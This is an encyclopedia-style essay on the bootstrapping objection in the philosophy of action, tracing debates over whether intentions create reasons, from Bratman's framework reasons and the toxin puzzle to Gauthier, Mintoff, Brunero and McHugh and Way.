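# The bootstrapping objection: can forming an intention give you a reason to act?

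## Reasons, intentions and the question between them

The bootstrapping objection is an argument against the idea that a person can create a reason to do something merely by deciding to do it. It belongs to the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to act and to act for reasons. The American philosopher Michael Bratman pressed the objection in the 1980s. Philosophers have since disagreed about how much it proves, and about what a decision does change if it doesn't change a person's reasons.

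If you decided yesterday to phone a colleague today, and the day passes without your calling, has anything gone wrong?

Verbeek, who presents this case in *On the Normativity of Intentions*, thinks that something went wrong in two senses. The first failure is causal, because decisions usually lead to the acts decided on and this one surprisingly did not. The second is normative, meaning that you fell short of some standard, though not necessarily a moral one. If you had decided to poison a rich uncle for his money and never got round to it, everyone should be glad, but on Verbeek's view you would still have failed in some way as a person carrying out a plan.

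Whether you are at fault depends largely on why you did not call. If somebody forced you to do something else, you are not at fault. If you learned during the day that the call was unnecessary, or saw that it had been a bad idea from the start, you were probably right to drop it. But you do seem to be at fault if you decided to call while believing that your colleague was too ill to answer, if you left your phone at home and went nowhere near another one, or if you kept reopening the question, without learning anything new, until it was too late to call.

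The simplest account of the fault is that deciding to telephone gave you a reason to telephone, which you then ignored. Verbeek calls this the naïve explanation. He reports that most authors reject it, though he defends a version of it. To judge it, one needs a clearer idea of what reasons and intentions are.

### Reasons, weight and what one ought to do

A *normative* reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A *motivating* reason is a consideration in light of which someone acts. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he thinks, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so his motivating reason is not a normative reason to kill her, even if infidelity could ever count in favour of murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which uses this example, also distinguishes an *explanatory* reason, which here is the fact that Othello believes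 she has been unfaithful.

Nobody in the debate doubts that intentions explain actions, as in "She rang because she had decided to." The dispute is over whether her decision also counted in favour of ringing.

Reasons can conflict. You might have a reason to tell a joke, because it is funny, and a reason not to, because it will embarrass someone. Philosophers call each of these a *pro tanto* reason, which means that it has some weight but other reasons can outweigh it. What you ought to do depends on how the reasons compare. If the embarrassment outweighs the humor, you ought not to tell the joke. If neither reason outweighs the other, you may tell it, but it isn't true that you ought to.

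Even a weak reason can settle what you ought to do when there are no opposing reasons. Suppose you have no reason to make a certain phone call and no reason not to. If deciding to make the call gives you any reason at all, then you now ought to make it. The philosopher John Broome, whom Verbeek quotes, finds that implausible. So defenders of the naïve explanation gain little by saying that decisions create only weak reasons.

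The picture of weights on a scale is limited because reasons do not always add up in a simple way, and some pairs of reasons may not be comparable at all. Joseph Raz also described *exclusionary* reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. An exclusionary reason takes those other reasons off the scale instead of outweighing them.

Reasons also need to be distinguished from rationality. Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, imagines a doctor who convincingly tells you that a drug will cure you, when in fact it will kill you. As Cullity uses the word, you have no reason to take the drug, because when you deliberate you want to find out what the drug will really do. Yet taking it is rational, given your evidence. He admits that ordinary speech does not require this usage, and some philosophers hold that a person's reasons depend on what that person knows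 or could know. But the distinction lets us say that a decision affects what it is rational for you to do while leaving open whether it affects your reasons.

### What an intention does

To intend to do something is to be settled on doing it, now or later. Cullity defines a decision as the conscious formation of an intention.

Intending involves wanting, at least in the thin sense in which a person who reluctantly does her duty wants to do it. But wanting is not enough for intending, even when the want is stronger than all its rivals, because an intention settles the question of what to do, which a desire leaves open. You can want to ring your colleague at three and also want to be at the faculty meeting at three, knowing that you cannot do both, without being irrational. But if you *intend* to do both, knowing that you cannot, something is wrong.

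The line between intention and prediction is harder to draw, partly because the words "I am going to ring him" can express either. There are cases of each without the other, several of them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). You can expect to trip over a step, or to mispronounce a word, without intending to. A forgetful man can intend to post his bills on the way to work without believing that he will. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that an intention is partly a belief about what one is going to do. They reply that the forgetful man may only intend to try, or that forming the intention may make him more confident than he would otherwise be. Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished intention from prediction by where the mistake lies if you do not ring. If you predicted that you would, your judgement was mistaken, but if you intended to, the mistake lies in what you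 did, unless you were wrong about how to ring him or whether you could.

Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons for having intentions about the future instead of making each decision when the time comes to act. First, deliberation takes time and effort, which are often scarce at the moment of action, so it helps to deliberate beforehand. Second, people need to coordinate their actions with those of others and with their own actions at other times.

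His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has the plan, he no longer has to ask whether to go, but he does have to ask how to get from the hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to see an old friend that afternoon, which rules it out. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the visit, and between those he weighs speed and convenience against cost in the usual way. His intentions determined which question he had to answer and which options were open before he weighed any of them.

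In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used the same ideas to design an artificial agent with limited computing power. They stress that plans are normally partial. You can decide to buy a book before deciding which route to take to the shop or how to pay. A plan to spend all your cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but it need not conflict with a plan just to buy the book, since you could use a card. They also point out that a plan gives you an assumption to use in further planning. Once you have decided to attend a meeting, you can usually arrange the rest of the day assuming you will be there.

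None of this works if you keep changing your mind, so intentions have to resist reconsideration to some degree. They cannot resist it completely, because people make plans without knowing much of what will happen. Bratman imagines arriving at a theatre to find that the tickets cost more than he expected. He could stop and reconsider, but that takes time and may disturb other plans built around this one. On his view, it is often reasonable to go ahead as planned, even when someone who stopped to reconsider would reasonably choose something else.

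The telephone case fits this account closely, as Verbeek observes. Deciding to ring a man you believe cannot answer violates the demand that plans be consistent with beliefs. Leaving the phone at home is a failure of *means-end coherence*, which is intending the means you believe necessary to an end you intend. An intention subject to endless second thoughts is too unstable to be useful. But these are claims about how a planner ought to function, and one can accept them without holding that the decision was a reason to ring.

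### Four claims about what an intention changes

"Intentions matter" can mean several things, and people on both sides of the dispute have run them together. At least four claims are worth separating:

1. An intention to do A is a reason to do A.
2. An intention to do A is a reason to take the means to A.
3. An intention to do A is a reason to keep that intention.
4. An intention to do A makes some combinations of attitudes irrational, without being a reason for anything.

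The claim about the act itself is the naïve explanation in general form. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, offers a case that supports it less than it seems to. Before he forms any intention to mow his lawn, mowing it is not rational, given the effort. Afterwards it seems to have become rational, since people would not usually call a man irrational for mowing his lawn because he intended to. But they can decline to call him irrational without granting that he now has a reason to mow that he lacked before.

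A person could reject that claim and still think that intentions give reasons for *means*. Suppose you have equally good reasons to learn the piano and to study the works of David Hume, and you pick the piano. You now seem to have a reason to practise every day, partly because you picked the piano, even though picking it adds nothing to the case for the piano over Hume. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, describes why such reasons are difficult to explain. If the intention supplies them directly, the bootstrapping objection applies. If they come only from the reasons for the end, the account gives the wrong result where several options are permissible. For instance, your reasons for studying Hume are still as good as they were, yet you seem to have no comparable reason to spend the morning on his essays. White also rejects the suggestion that the intention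 matters only as a basis for predicting what you will do.

One argument for the claim about means is that it is pointless to take steps towards something you are not going to do, so you have no reason to take them until you have decided to do it. Cullity replies that you cannot get rid of reasons by ignoring them. Deciding on something you will never do is just as pointless as preparing for it, yet nobody concludes that there was no reason to decide on it.

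The claim about keeping an intention concerns an attitude, not an act. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* summarises Bratman's theory as holding that a person who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up. If reconsidering whether to ring your colleague would take the whole morning, that is a reason not to reconsider, but it is not a reason to ring.

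Philosophers disagree about how far reasons for intending can differ from reasons for acting. According to *Reasons to Intend*, there can be reasons to form an intention about the future that are independent of the reasons to act as intended. Cullity, discussing cases like the drug, holds that the reasons for deciding to do something are the same as the reasons for doing it. Philosophers also disagree about which kind of reason explains the other. In *The Primacy of the Practical*, Brunero (2024) uses the term "Action-First" for theorists such as Jonathan Dancy, who explain reasons for intentions by reasons for action. Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way instead explain reasons for action by reasons for intentions. If the only reasons for keeping an intention were reasons for the act, it would be hard to separate the claim about keeping the intention from the claim about the act.

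Combinations of attitudes can also be irrational. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of believing that you are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that you have overcooked the eggs. These beliefs do not fit together, and we can see that without knowing anything about the eggs. Intentions can similarly fail to fit with beliefs or with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* accordingly distinguishes which responses would cohere with a person's other attitudes from what she has reason to do.

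In a case described by Cullity, you believe there is decisive reason not to go to Sunday's concert, because you have to prepare for a meeting you are chairing on Monday. You decide to go anyway, but are too lazy to book a ticket before they sell out. You have been irrational twice, first in deciding against your own judgement and then in failing to carry out the decision. The second lapse matters more for this debate, because you yourself did not think there was sufficient reason to go. If your fault was ignoring a reason to buy the ticket, it is hard to say where that reason came from.

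Having an end does not always mean that you ought to take the means to it. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, notes that the means may be wicked or crazy, and then you ought not to take them. Calling something a requirement also does not settle whether there is a reason to comply with it. Convention requires you to offer your right hand when you shake hands, but you may still have no reason to do what convention requires. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, asks the same question about rationality and says he is agnostic. He is sure that a person is irrational if she intends an end but does not intend what she believes to be a necessary means to it, but he leaves open whether she always has a reason to avoid that condition. Philosophers also disagree about whether such a requirement applies to the whole combination of attitudes or to one attitude given the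 others.

### The puzzle

Of the four claims, those that make an intention a reason for the act or for the means are the most vulnerable to the bootstrapping objection. The problem is clearest when the end is bad. On the naïve explanation, deciding to poison your uncle could give you a reason to poison him and a reason to buy the poison. Broome thinks it not credible that merely adopting an end gives you a reason to pursue it, when the end may be "pointless, stupid or harmful".

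In *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Brunero lists Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard among those who think that intending an end does provide a reason for the means. T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang think an intention can provide a reason only as a tie-breaker, when a person has sufficient but not conclusive reason for each of several options. Bratman and Broome reject both views. Anyone who rejects them still needs some account of the person who decides to go to the concert but never buys the ticket.

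The puzzle is that intentions seem to make a normative difference, yet they also seem unable to create reasons. A person who forms an intention and then neglects the means to carry it out, or drops it for no reason, seems to have gone wrong in a way she could not have without the intention. But nobody can make an act worth doing just by deciding to do it.

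## Bratman states the objection, 1981–1987

Bratman encountered the bootstrapping problem while working out his own theory of intention. In the early 1980s he wrote a series of papers on plans and their place in reasoning, including "Intention and Means-End Reasoning" (1981), and he developed their themes in the book *Intention, Plans and Practical Reason* (1987). He thought that an intention is a state of mind in its own right and that people reason from their intentions when they work out what else to do, so he had to explain how an intention enters that reasoning. He used the bootstrapping argument to reject the obvious answer, that an intention is one more reason to weigh with the others.

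Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, credits Bratman with bringing the term "bootstrapping" into the debate. He remarks that in 1981 Bratman saw bootstrapping as a problem that a view on which intentions are reasons has to keep under control, not as proof that the view is false. Bratman partly keeps this approach in his 1987 book, where he still calls intentions reasons of a special kind. Later philosophers often treat the argument as a refutation of any view on which intentions are reasons.

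### Why intentions had to be more than desires and beliefs

When Bratman began, many philosophers explained intentional action by pairing a desire with a belief. You raise your arm with the intention of signalling for a cab because you want to signal for one and believe that raising your arm will do it. On this view there is no further state of intending, and "intention" is just a word for how the action, the desire and the belief are connected. Bratman calls this a "glue theory". Some philosophers extended it to the future, so that your intention to fly home on Sunday would also be some combination of desires and beliefs.

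According to Sergio Tenenbaum, the orthodox view before Bratman was that you are instrumentally rational if on each occasion you choose the action that best satisfies your desires, given your beliefs. On this view, a past decision matters only if it has affected what you now want or believe.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Something other than those desires and beliefs then explains why they are set on that option.

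Intentions also have to be consistent in a way that desires do not, and a case from the 1984 paper shows how distinctive this requirement is. A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target with a missile in each. He knows that he cannot hit both targets, because the machines shut down if he is about to. But each game is difficult and there is a reward for hitting either target, so it seems sensible to improve his chances by trying for both. Yet he would be irrational if he *intended* to hit target 1 and also intended to hit target 2, knowing that he could not do both. Bratman concludes that the man can hit target 1 intentionally without having intended to hit it. Bratman's aim was to refute the view that we intend whatever we do intentionally, but the case also shows that a person can pursue two goals he knows to be incompatible without violating the consistency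 requirement on intentions.

Bratman explains the rule pragmatically. Intentions that cannot all succeed, given what we believe about the world, are badly suited to coordinating what we do. He calls the ability to settle on plans "a kind of universal means" because it helps us pursue very different goals.

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, denies that any of this takes a separate state of mind and defends the older view that intentions are desire-belief pairs. If he is right, an intention adds nothing to the desires and beliefs behind it. Bratman had argued that an intention was something extra, so he had to explain how much it should count.

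### The akratic argument

You have a *desire-belief reason* for an act when you want something and believe the act would help bring it about. An intention might work the same way, adding some weight of its own in favour of the act and the means to it. In the second chapter of his 1987 book, Bratman tests this idea on an *akratic* intention, one formed against one's own judgement about what is best.

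Suppose you can go to a piano concert tonight (F) or to a play (E), but not both. You think it over and judge that the concert is better. Say your reasons for the concert have a weight of 10 and your reasons for the play have a weight of 9. You then decide on the play anyway, even though you still think the concert is the better choice.

You need a ticket for either evening, and we can assume that your reasons for going count just as strongly as reasons to buy the ticket. Before you decided, your reasons for buying the concert ticket had a weight of 10, and your reasons for buying the theatre ticket had a weight of 9. If your intention to go to the theatre counts as a further reason with a weight of 2, the total for the theatre ticket rises to 11, and you now have most reason to buy that ticket.

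But your decision hasn't made the play any better or the concert any worse. You yourself consider the decision a mistake, yet it now provides the support that it lacked. Bratman finds this odd from the agent's own point of view. If you think your intention is ill-advised, why would you treat it as one more point in favor of the means to carry it out?

Giving the intention less weight doesn't solve the problem, because an intention tips the balance whenever its weight is greater than the gap between the two options. A weight of 0.5 would not tip this case, since the play would reach only 9.5, but it would tip a case in which the reasons stood at 10 and 9.7. For any positive weight, some pair of options will be close enough. Even where the balance doesn't tip, the result is strange, because forming the mistaken intention would itself halve the size of the mistake.

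One could reply that the trouble comes from the akrasia, and that intentions formed by sound deliberation might still be reasons. Philosophers have pursued this reply at length more recently. White, however, gives an argument that does not depend on akrasia. When you deliberate about which end to adopt, you compare the reasons for and against each, and the comparison is supposed to lead you to an intention. If the strength of the reasons depended on what you intended, you would have to know which end you were going to choose before you could compare the reasons.

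White thinks the same argument covers reasons for means. Whether an end is worth adopting depends partly on what you would have to do to achieve it. If the theatre ticket costs more than the play is worth to you, that counts against going to the play. So if intending to see the play gave you an extra reason to pay for the ticket, it would also improve the case for the play. His example is a decision to rotate the square tiles in his bathroom by 90 degrees, which would leave the floor looking and working exactly as before. He would have to tear up the tiles, rotate them and stick them down again. If his decision gave him a reason for each of these steps, it would give him a reason for the whole project, because the steps together are the project. So a philosopher who admits that intentions are not reasons for the intended act cannot safely claim instead that they are reasons for the means.

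White's argument is strongest for someone who is still choosing an end. It applies less to someone who has chosen one and is now working out the details, which is the case that most interested Bratman.

### Intentions as framework reasons

Bratman replied to the problem by denying that intentions and desires enter deliberation in the same way. Intentions provide *framework reasons*, "reasons that shape what it is rational to decide to ...", by fixing which questions you have to answer and which options you can consider in answering them. You then weigh the remaining options using desire-belief reasons. When Bratman planned his trip to the airport, his plan to see a friend had already ruled out the afternoon limousine, so he didn't weigh it against the taxi and the bus.

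In the theatre example, once you intend to see the play, you have to decide how to get a ticket, and you might weigh the convenience of booking by telephone against the cheaper seats at the box office. Buying a concert ticket wouldn't help you get one for the play, and going to the concert is incompatible with your plan, so Bratman calls that option *inadmissible*. The reasons for the two evenings still weigh 10 and 9, and your intention doesn't add 2 to either.

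A filter of this kind differs from a weight in two ways. While the intention stands, it excludes the concert however good the concert is, whereas any advantage greater than 2 would override a weight of 2. If you reopen the question of where to go, the intention no longer excludes anything, and it adds no weight in favor of the play. Bratman's filter somewhat resembles Raz's exclusionary reasons, but it excludes options rather than other reasons.

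Bratman assumes that practical rationality is at bottom a matter of satisfying rational desires, though he thinks most of his theory would survive on other views, such as one based on an objectively good life. Intentions get their rational force from how the whole system of planning helps satisfy our desires over time, rather than by providing reasons in the basic way that desires and beliefs do. Your intention to see the play has a place in your deliberation because it is part of this useful system, so it doesn't have to be justified on its own merits.

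This gives Bratman two standpoints from which to assess what someone does. From inside the plan, you take the plan as given and compare only the options compatible with it. From outside, you treat the plan as open to question and compare all the options, using only your desire-belief reasons. Buying the theatre ticket makes sense from inside your akratic plan, but from outside it your reasons favour the concert by 10 to 9. The total of 11 came from mixing the two standpoints, by deciding where to go from outside the plan while still counting the plan as a reason.

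Buying the theatre ticket makes sense *given* the plan, but you can also put things right by giving up the plan, and you should if the only thing in its favor is a decision you regard as a mistake. This may look like bootstrapping in another form, since you still end up with a ticket, just as you would have if the intention had been a reason with a weight of 2 or 2,000. The difference is that the conclusion is now conditional on the plan. A great deal therefore depends on when it is reasonable to rely on a plan and when you have to reconsider it.

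### Judging habits of reconsideration

One extreme answer is that an intention deserves no protection at all. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given what one now believes, and he saw no general reason to act on it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. The opposite extreme is that intentions are stable by nature, so intending to do something commits you to doing it whatever your reasons were. Bratman suspects that the bootstrapping objection defeats this second view. Even an akratic intention would carry that commitment, since it is as much an intention as any other.

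His own answer starts from how new information can bear on a plan. If you learn that you cannot do what you intended, you have to reconsider, because you cannot rationally intend something you believe is impossible. If you learn of a further reason in favor of the plan, you normally have no cause to reconsider. The difficult cases are in between, such as finding that the theatre tickets are unexpectedly expensive, or hearing on the way that a string quartet is also playing tonight.

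Suppose this time that you chose the play reasonably, valuing it at 10 and the concert at 9, and that the higher price lowers the play's value to 8. If you stopped to reconsider, you would switch to the concert and gain 1. But if reconsidering itself loses you 2, you do better to go in and see the play. If the price had lowered the play's value to 5, you would gain 4 by switching, and reconsidering would be worth the loss of 2. Bratman calls the first a "not-worth-it" case and the second a "worth-it" case.

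People can't usually work this out at the theatre door, since anyone who regularly deliberated about whether to deliberate would get stuck. Instead, they have habits that lead them to notice some changes and overlook others. Bratman therefore evaluates the habits, and he counts a habit of reconsideration as reasonable if its expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of your rational desires is above a suitable threshold. Other things being equal, a good habit leads you to reconsider when it's worthwhile and not otherwise, though nobody's habits do this perfectly.

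Effects on coordination count as well. If I know you don't easily drop your plans, I will be more willing to arrange lunch with you and go out of my way to keep the appointment. The same is true when a person coordinates his own actions over time. Someone starting to write a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if he knows he won't treat every new consideration as an excuse to reopen the decision.

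Bratman concludes from this that if it was reasonable to form the intention, and has been reasonable not to reconsider it since, then it is reasonable to have it now. And if it is reasonable to have it now, it is reasonable to carry it out. So it can be reasonable for you to see the play even though you would have chosen the concert if you had started from scratch.

This argument does not show that the akratic theatregoer acts reasonably, because she did not form her intention reasonably. This is an important difference from the view that intentions have weight, which allows a bad decision to add 2 just as a good one could. Bratman argues that if someone has a good habit of sticking to decisions, the later act inherits whatever reasonableness the decision had, so an unreasonable decision contributes none.

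### When a good habit leads to a worse act

The theory judges habits by their consequences, and judges a particular action by whether a good habit produced it. Rule utilitarianism has the same structure, with moral rules in place of habits, and Bratman recognises that this leaves him open to an objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarians. Suppose you made a promise to someone dying on a desert island, and breaking it would now have the best consequences. A rule utilitarian says that you must keep the promise, because the rule of keeping promises has good consequences in general. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship", because someone who accepts a rule only for its consequences has no good reason to follow it when they can see that doing so will make things worse.

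The same can happen with plans. Suppose your habit of not reopening decisions over a change in price gains you 2 on ninety occasions out of a hundred and loses you 5 on the other ten. It is a good habit, because you gain 180 and lose 50, which leaves you 130 ahead. Tonight is one of the ten, and you realise this at the theatre door. The habit's overall benefit is no reason to lose 5 tonight, unless making an exception would damage the habit.

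In 1987 Bratman came close to assuming that any reasonable habit would contain an escape clause, under which you reconsider whenever it is obviously worth doing so. By 1992 he had seen that if the reasonableness of a habit depends on its consequences, a habit without an escape clause might sometimes be the reasonable one. So he restricted the theory instead. On the restricted version, when it is obvious to you that you would do better to reconsider, and you have no special reason to distrust your judgement, you have to reconsider whatever your habits, just as you would if you had learned that the plan was impossible.

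The restriction gives the right result at the theatre door, but it cannot rest on the consequences of habits, since Bratman concedes that those might support the opposite result. The case is also not quite like learning that a plan is impossible, because you can consistently intend to see a play and believe that the concert would be better. Going ahead looks more like akrasia, because you would be acting against your own clear view of what to do. If so, the theory relies on a prohibition of akrasia that the usefulness of planning does not explain.

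Bratman's defence is that the theory is for reflective agents, people who want to justify both their habits and each thing they do. Such a person could hardly believe that consequences justify her habit while ignoring an overwhelming argument from consequences in the case before her. He conjectures that the restriction may be unnecessary in artificial intelligence. The designers of a planning system can build in whichever general strategy of reconsideration works best in the long run. They are reasoning only about the strategy, so they don't have to reconcile it with a separate argument about a particular act. Edward McClennen would drop the restriction for people too. David Gauthier, whom Mintoff quotes, also thinks it can be rational to keep a commitment when another act would now be better, provided you still expect to do better than if you had never made it.

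With the restriction in place, a generally good habit can make it reasonable for you to do something that your own reasons oppose, but only as long as this isn't obvious to you. Calling the act reasonable is a judgment about you and how you manage your decisions. The habit doesn't make the play better than the concert or make your intention a reason to see the play. The theory is rather vague about cases in which you half suspect that you should change your plans but would need some thought to be sure.

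The demand for means-end coherence raises a similar difficulty. Bratman can say that planners generally do better if they take the means to their ends. But it is hard to see how this applies to a man who decides to poison his rich uncle and never buys the poison, since his incoherence does some good. In the abstract of a lecture, Bratman (2016) admits that it is unclear what is wrong with failing to intend the means when you have no good reason for the end, and he asks why sticking to a plan is not "a kind of bad faith". He mentions the two-tier pragmatic account there as one of several possible answers, and in his later work he looked for a better one in self-governance.

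## The toxin puzzle and reasons to intend, 1983 onward

People usually form an intention because they expect to benefit from doing what they intend. But they can also benefit from having an intention, whether or not they carry it out. In "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which the only benefit comes from having the intention. Philosophers have since used the case to study how reasons for intending relate to reasons for acting.

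As Mintoff recounts the case, someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no other harm. They can tell whether you have the intention, and will pay you tomorrow morning if you do. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money.

Most people would gladly put up with a day's illness for a million dollars, but by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. It can only make you ill. If nothing else depends on your drinking, you will have a reason not to drink and no reason to drink. You can work this out tonight, and it is hard to see how you could then intend to drink.

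The million dollars is a reason to intend, at midnight, to drink the toxin. It is not a reason to drink it, because you don't have to drink to get the money. If deciding to drink could create a strong enough reason to drink, you could decide tonight, collect the money in the morning and drink in the afternoon with good reason. The puzzle therefore shows how useful bootstrapping would be and how hard it is to believe that anyone can do it.

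### Gauthier's test

David Gauthier holds that it can be rational to keep a commitment even when another act would now be better, a view that could justify drinking the toxin. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), which Mintoff quotes, he argues that once you are committed, you should consider only acts compatible with the commitment, provided you expect your life to go better by making and keeping it than by making no commitment.

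Mintoff applies this to his lawn-mowing example. He offers you thirty dollars now if you mow his lawn while he is away for the next ten weeks. You are not friends and may never meet again. Once he has paid, mowing would take effort and gain you nothing. But he won't pay unless he expects you to mow, so if you cannot assure him that you will, you both lose a beneficial deal.

Suppose you would pay $1,000 to avoid a day's illness and $20 to avoid the effort of mowing. Your possible gains are then as follows.

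| | Commit and carry it out | Commit, take the money and do no more | Never commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Lawn | $10 | $30 | $0 |

Gauthier's test compares carrying out the commitment with never having made it. Drinking passes because $999,000 is better than nothing, and mowing passes because $10 is. It doesn't matter on this test that you would do better still by taking the money and not following through.

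The test does not make every commitment binding. Suppose you threaten to sue a neighbour unless he pays $500 for a fence he broke, and he refuses. If suing would cost you $2,000 and recover $500, carrying out the threat would leave you $1,500 worse off than if you had never made it, so suing fails the test. Bratman's akratic theatregoer also fails it, because she could have gone to the better concert if she had not made her bad decision. Gauthier's view therefore avoids the simplest bootstrapping cases.

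Critics object to the comparison itself, because tomorrow afternoon you can drink or not drink, but you can no longer choose never to have committed yourself. Howard Sobel, whom Mintoff discusses, says the supposed power of intentions to make acts rational is like magic. A defender of Gauthier can reply that people who deliberate in his way end up with $999,000, while people who consider only what drinking will bring about cannot form the intention and get nothing. That is a good argument for wanting to be the kind of person who drinks, but it doesn't show that drinking is worth doing, and Smart's complaint about rule-worship applies here too.

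Ulrike Heuer, in *Reasons to Intend*, makes a similar point against Edward McClennen, who thinks that people can handle such cases by forming resolutions. She compares drinking the toxin with following a policy of eating no sweets for two months. One sweet on a particular day might make no difference, but a dieter who starts deciding case by case may never lose the weight, so he has something to gain from refusing even that sweet. Drinking the toxin brings no such gain, because you get everything you wanted by intending to drink and then not drinking.

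### The no-regret condition

Bratman also wanted to explain how it can be rational to stick to a plan when you would now prefer to do something else, without defending drinking the toxin. He proposed a *no-regret condition* in his essay "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention", in his collection *Faces of Intention* (1999). Roughly, if you would later be glad you had stuck to the plan and would regret abandoning it, that supports sticking to it now, other things being equal.

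Suppose you plan to practise the piano this evening, but when evening comes you would rather watch television. Tomorrow you will be glad if you practised and sorry if you didn't, so the plan satisfies the condition. The toxin plan fails it, because if you drink, you will look back on a day of illness that gained you nothing, since the money was already yours. If you don't drink, you will have nothing to regret. The lawn plan also fails, assuming you care only about money and effort, because after ten weeks of mowing you would wish you had kept the thirty dollars and stayed at home.

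So Gauthier and Bratman agree about resisting some temptations but disagree about cases in which the benefit comes before the act. A drawback of Bratman's condition is that two rational people who care only about their own gains, and know this about each other, cannot make the lawn deal even though both would profit from it. Most people would feel bound to mow, but this might be because they had given their word to someone who relied on it rather than because they had formed an intention.

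If you cared only about the money, you could try lying about your intention to mow. David Velleman argued that this plan is hard to make sense of, even for the person who has it. If you imagine the other person seeing through it, you will give it up as useless. But if you then imagine him seeing that you have given it up, the plan looks promising again, and the cycle repeats endlessly. Velleman concluded that this instability gives us a reason to be honest. Hinchman (2010) replies in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* that a liar could easily explain his plan to an accomplice, so the plan is intelligible even though its victim must not know about it. If Hinchman is right, a selfish mower needs a real intention only when the other person is good at detecting false ones. Lying would not work in Kavka's case, because the person with the money can tell what you intend.

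### Mintoff's four accounts

Mintoff starts with a much smaller version of the puzzle, which he takes from Sobel. Someone offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. He will pay you now and doesn't care whether you hand it over. Mintoff thinks that a rational person could form this intention and get the nickel. Before you formed the intention, handing over the pencil was a slight bother, and you had no reason to do it. But a rational person does not intend to do irrational things, so Mintoff concludes that handing it over must have become rational. He then considers four kinds of explanation for this change.

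*Reductive* accounts adopt the desire-belief view, on which intending to mow a lawn consists in expecting to mow it and wanting to do so more than anything else. If that view is right, anyone who forms the intention acquires a new desire, and perhaps a new reason with it. Mintoff sets these accounts aside because he has argued elsewhere that intentions do not reduce to desires and beliefs.

*Constraint* accounts hold that a decision makes an act rational by removing the alternatives. Sobel compares this to a woman handcuffing herself to the stove so that she can't answer the door, except that the restraint is mental. Mintoff objects that the result would not be an intention, because a woman in handcuffs may still be desperate to open the door and can't reconsider if she discovers that she has made a mistake. She might instead form an ordinary intention and then make it irrevocable, for instance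 by suppressing every thought of the reasons against it, but that would damage her ability to deliberate. An irrevocable intention would be useful in the toxin case, but Mintoff points out that this doesn't show that rational people can form one, just as the usefulness of having only true beliefs doesn't show that they can achieve that.

On *indirection* accounts, an intention makes an act rational with the help of a further desire or belief. For example, you might value being steadfast. Suppose two routes to San Francisco are equally good and you choose Route 101. Your choice adds 2 to that route's value because you like to do what you decided to do. Then you learn that a new section of Route 280 has opened, making that route better by 1. You would have chosen Route 280 if you had known, and switching is no trouble, so you ought to switch. Yet your liking for steadfastness would keep you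 on Route 101.

Thomas Pink more promisingly suggests that a decision can lead you to do things that make carrying it out more attractive. Once you decide to holiday in France, you pay deposits on hotels, and these make it more costly not to go. Mintoff agrees that decisions sometimes work like this, but driving to someone's house and unloading a mower doesn't make mowing his lawn any more attractive. You also can't treat your intention as evidence that mowing was the best thing to do when all the evidence you had before forming it suggested otherwise.

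That leaves *commitment* accounts, such as Gauthier's, on which intentions are reasons independently of any desire. Mintoff doesn't defend one here, and concludes only that the failure of the alternatives makes commitment accounts worth investigating.

His argument by elimination depends on the assumption that handing over the pencil became rational. The pencil case has the same structure as the toxin case, and he admits that you seem to have no ordinary, revocable way of intending to drink the toxin. Someone could say the same about handing over the pencil. We may be more willing to believe that a rational person could intend to do it because it is easy and we can readily imagine a small reason for it, such as politeness. If there were no such reason, it would be less obvious that she could form the intention, and there might be nothing for the four accounts to explain.

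### Which reasons come first?

In ordinary cases, the same facts are reasons to act and reasons to intend to act. Brunero's example is nice weather, which is a reason both to take a walk this afternoon and to intend to take one. He thinks the reason to walk explains the reason to intend, because intending is a means to walking. If you have a reason to see an exhibition and need a ticket to get in, you have a reason to buy the ticket. You also won't get there unless you intend to go, so you have a reason to intend to go. Brunero sees no justification for treating the intention differently from the ticket.

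On this view, reasons pass from the act to the intention. In the toxin case the benefit is attached to the intention, so there is no reason for the act. If the million dollars gives you a reason to produce the intention, it may also give you a reason to do things that would produce it, such as visiting a hypnotist. But drinking the toxin tomorrow is not a means to intending tonight to drink it. Brunero sets the case aside as involving the "wrong kind of reason", philosophers' term for a benefit of having an attitude that has no bearing on the merits of the attitude's object.

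McHugh and Way (2022), in *All Reasons Are Fundamentally for Attitudes*, defend the reverse order. They claim that a reason to go to the pub just is a reason to intend to go. One of their arguments assumes that a reason must be something you can act on. Suppose you take a book to work because your reading group meets this afternoon. You act for that reason only if you are carrying out an intention held for that reason. If you took the book without knowing it was in your bag, you didn't take it because of the reading group. So when you act for a reason, you treat it as a reason for your intention. If it really is a reason to act, you are right to treat it this way, so it must also be a reason to intend.

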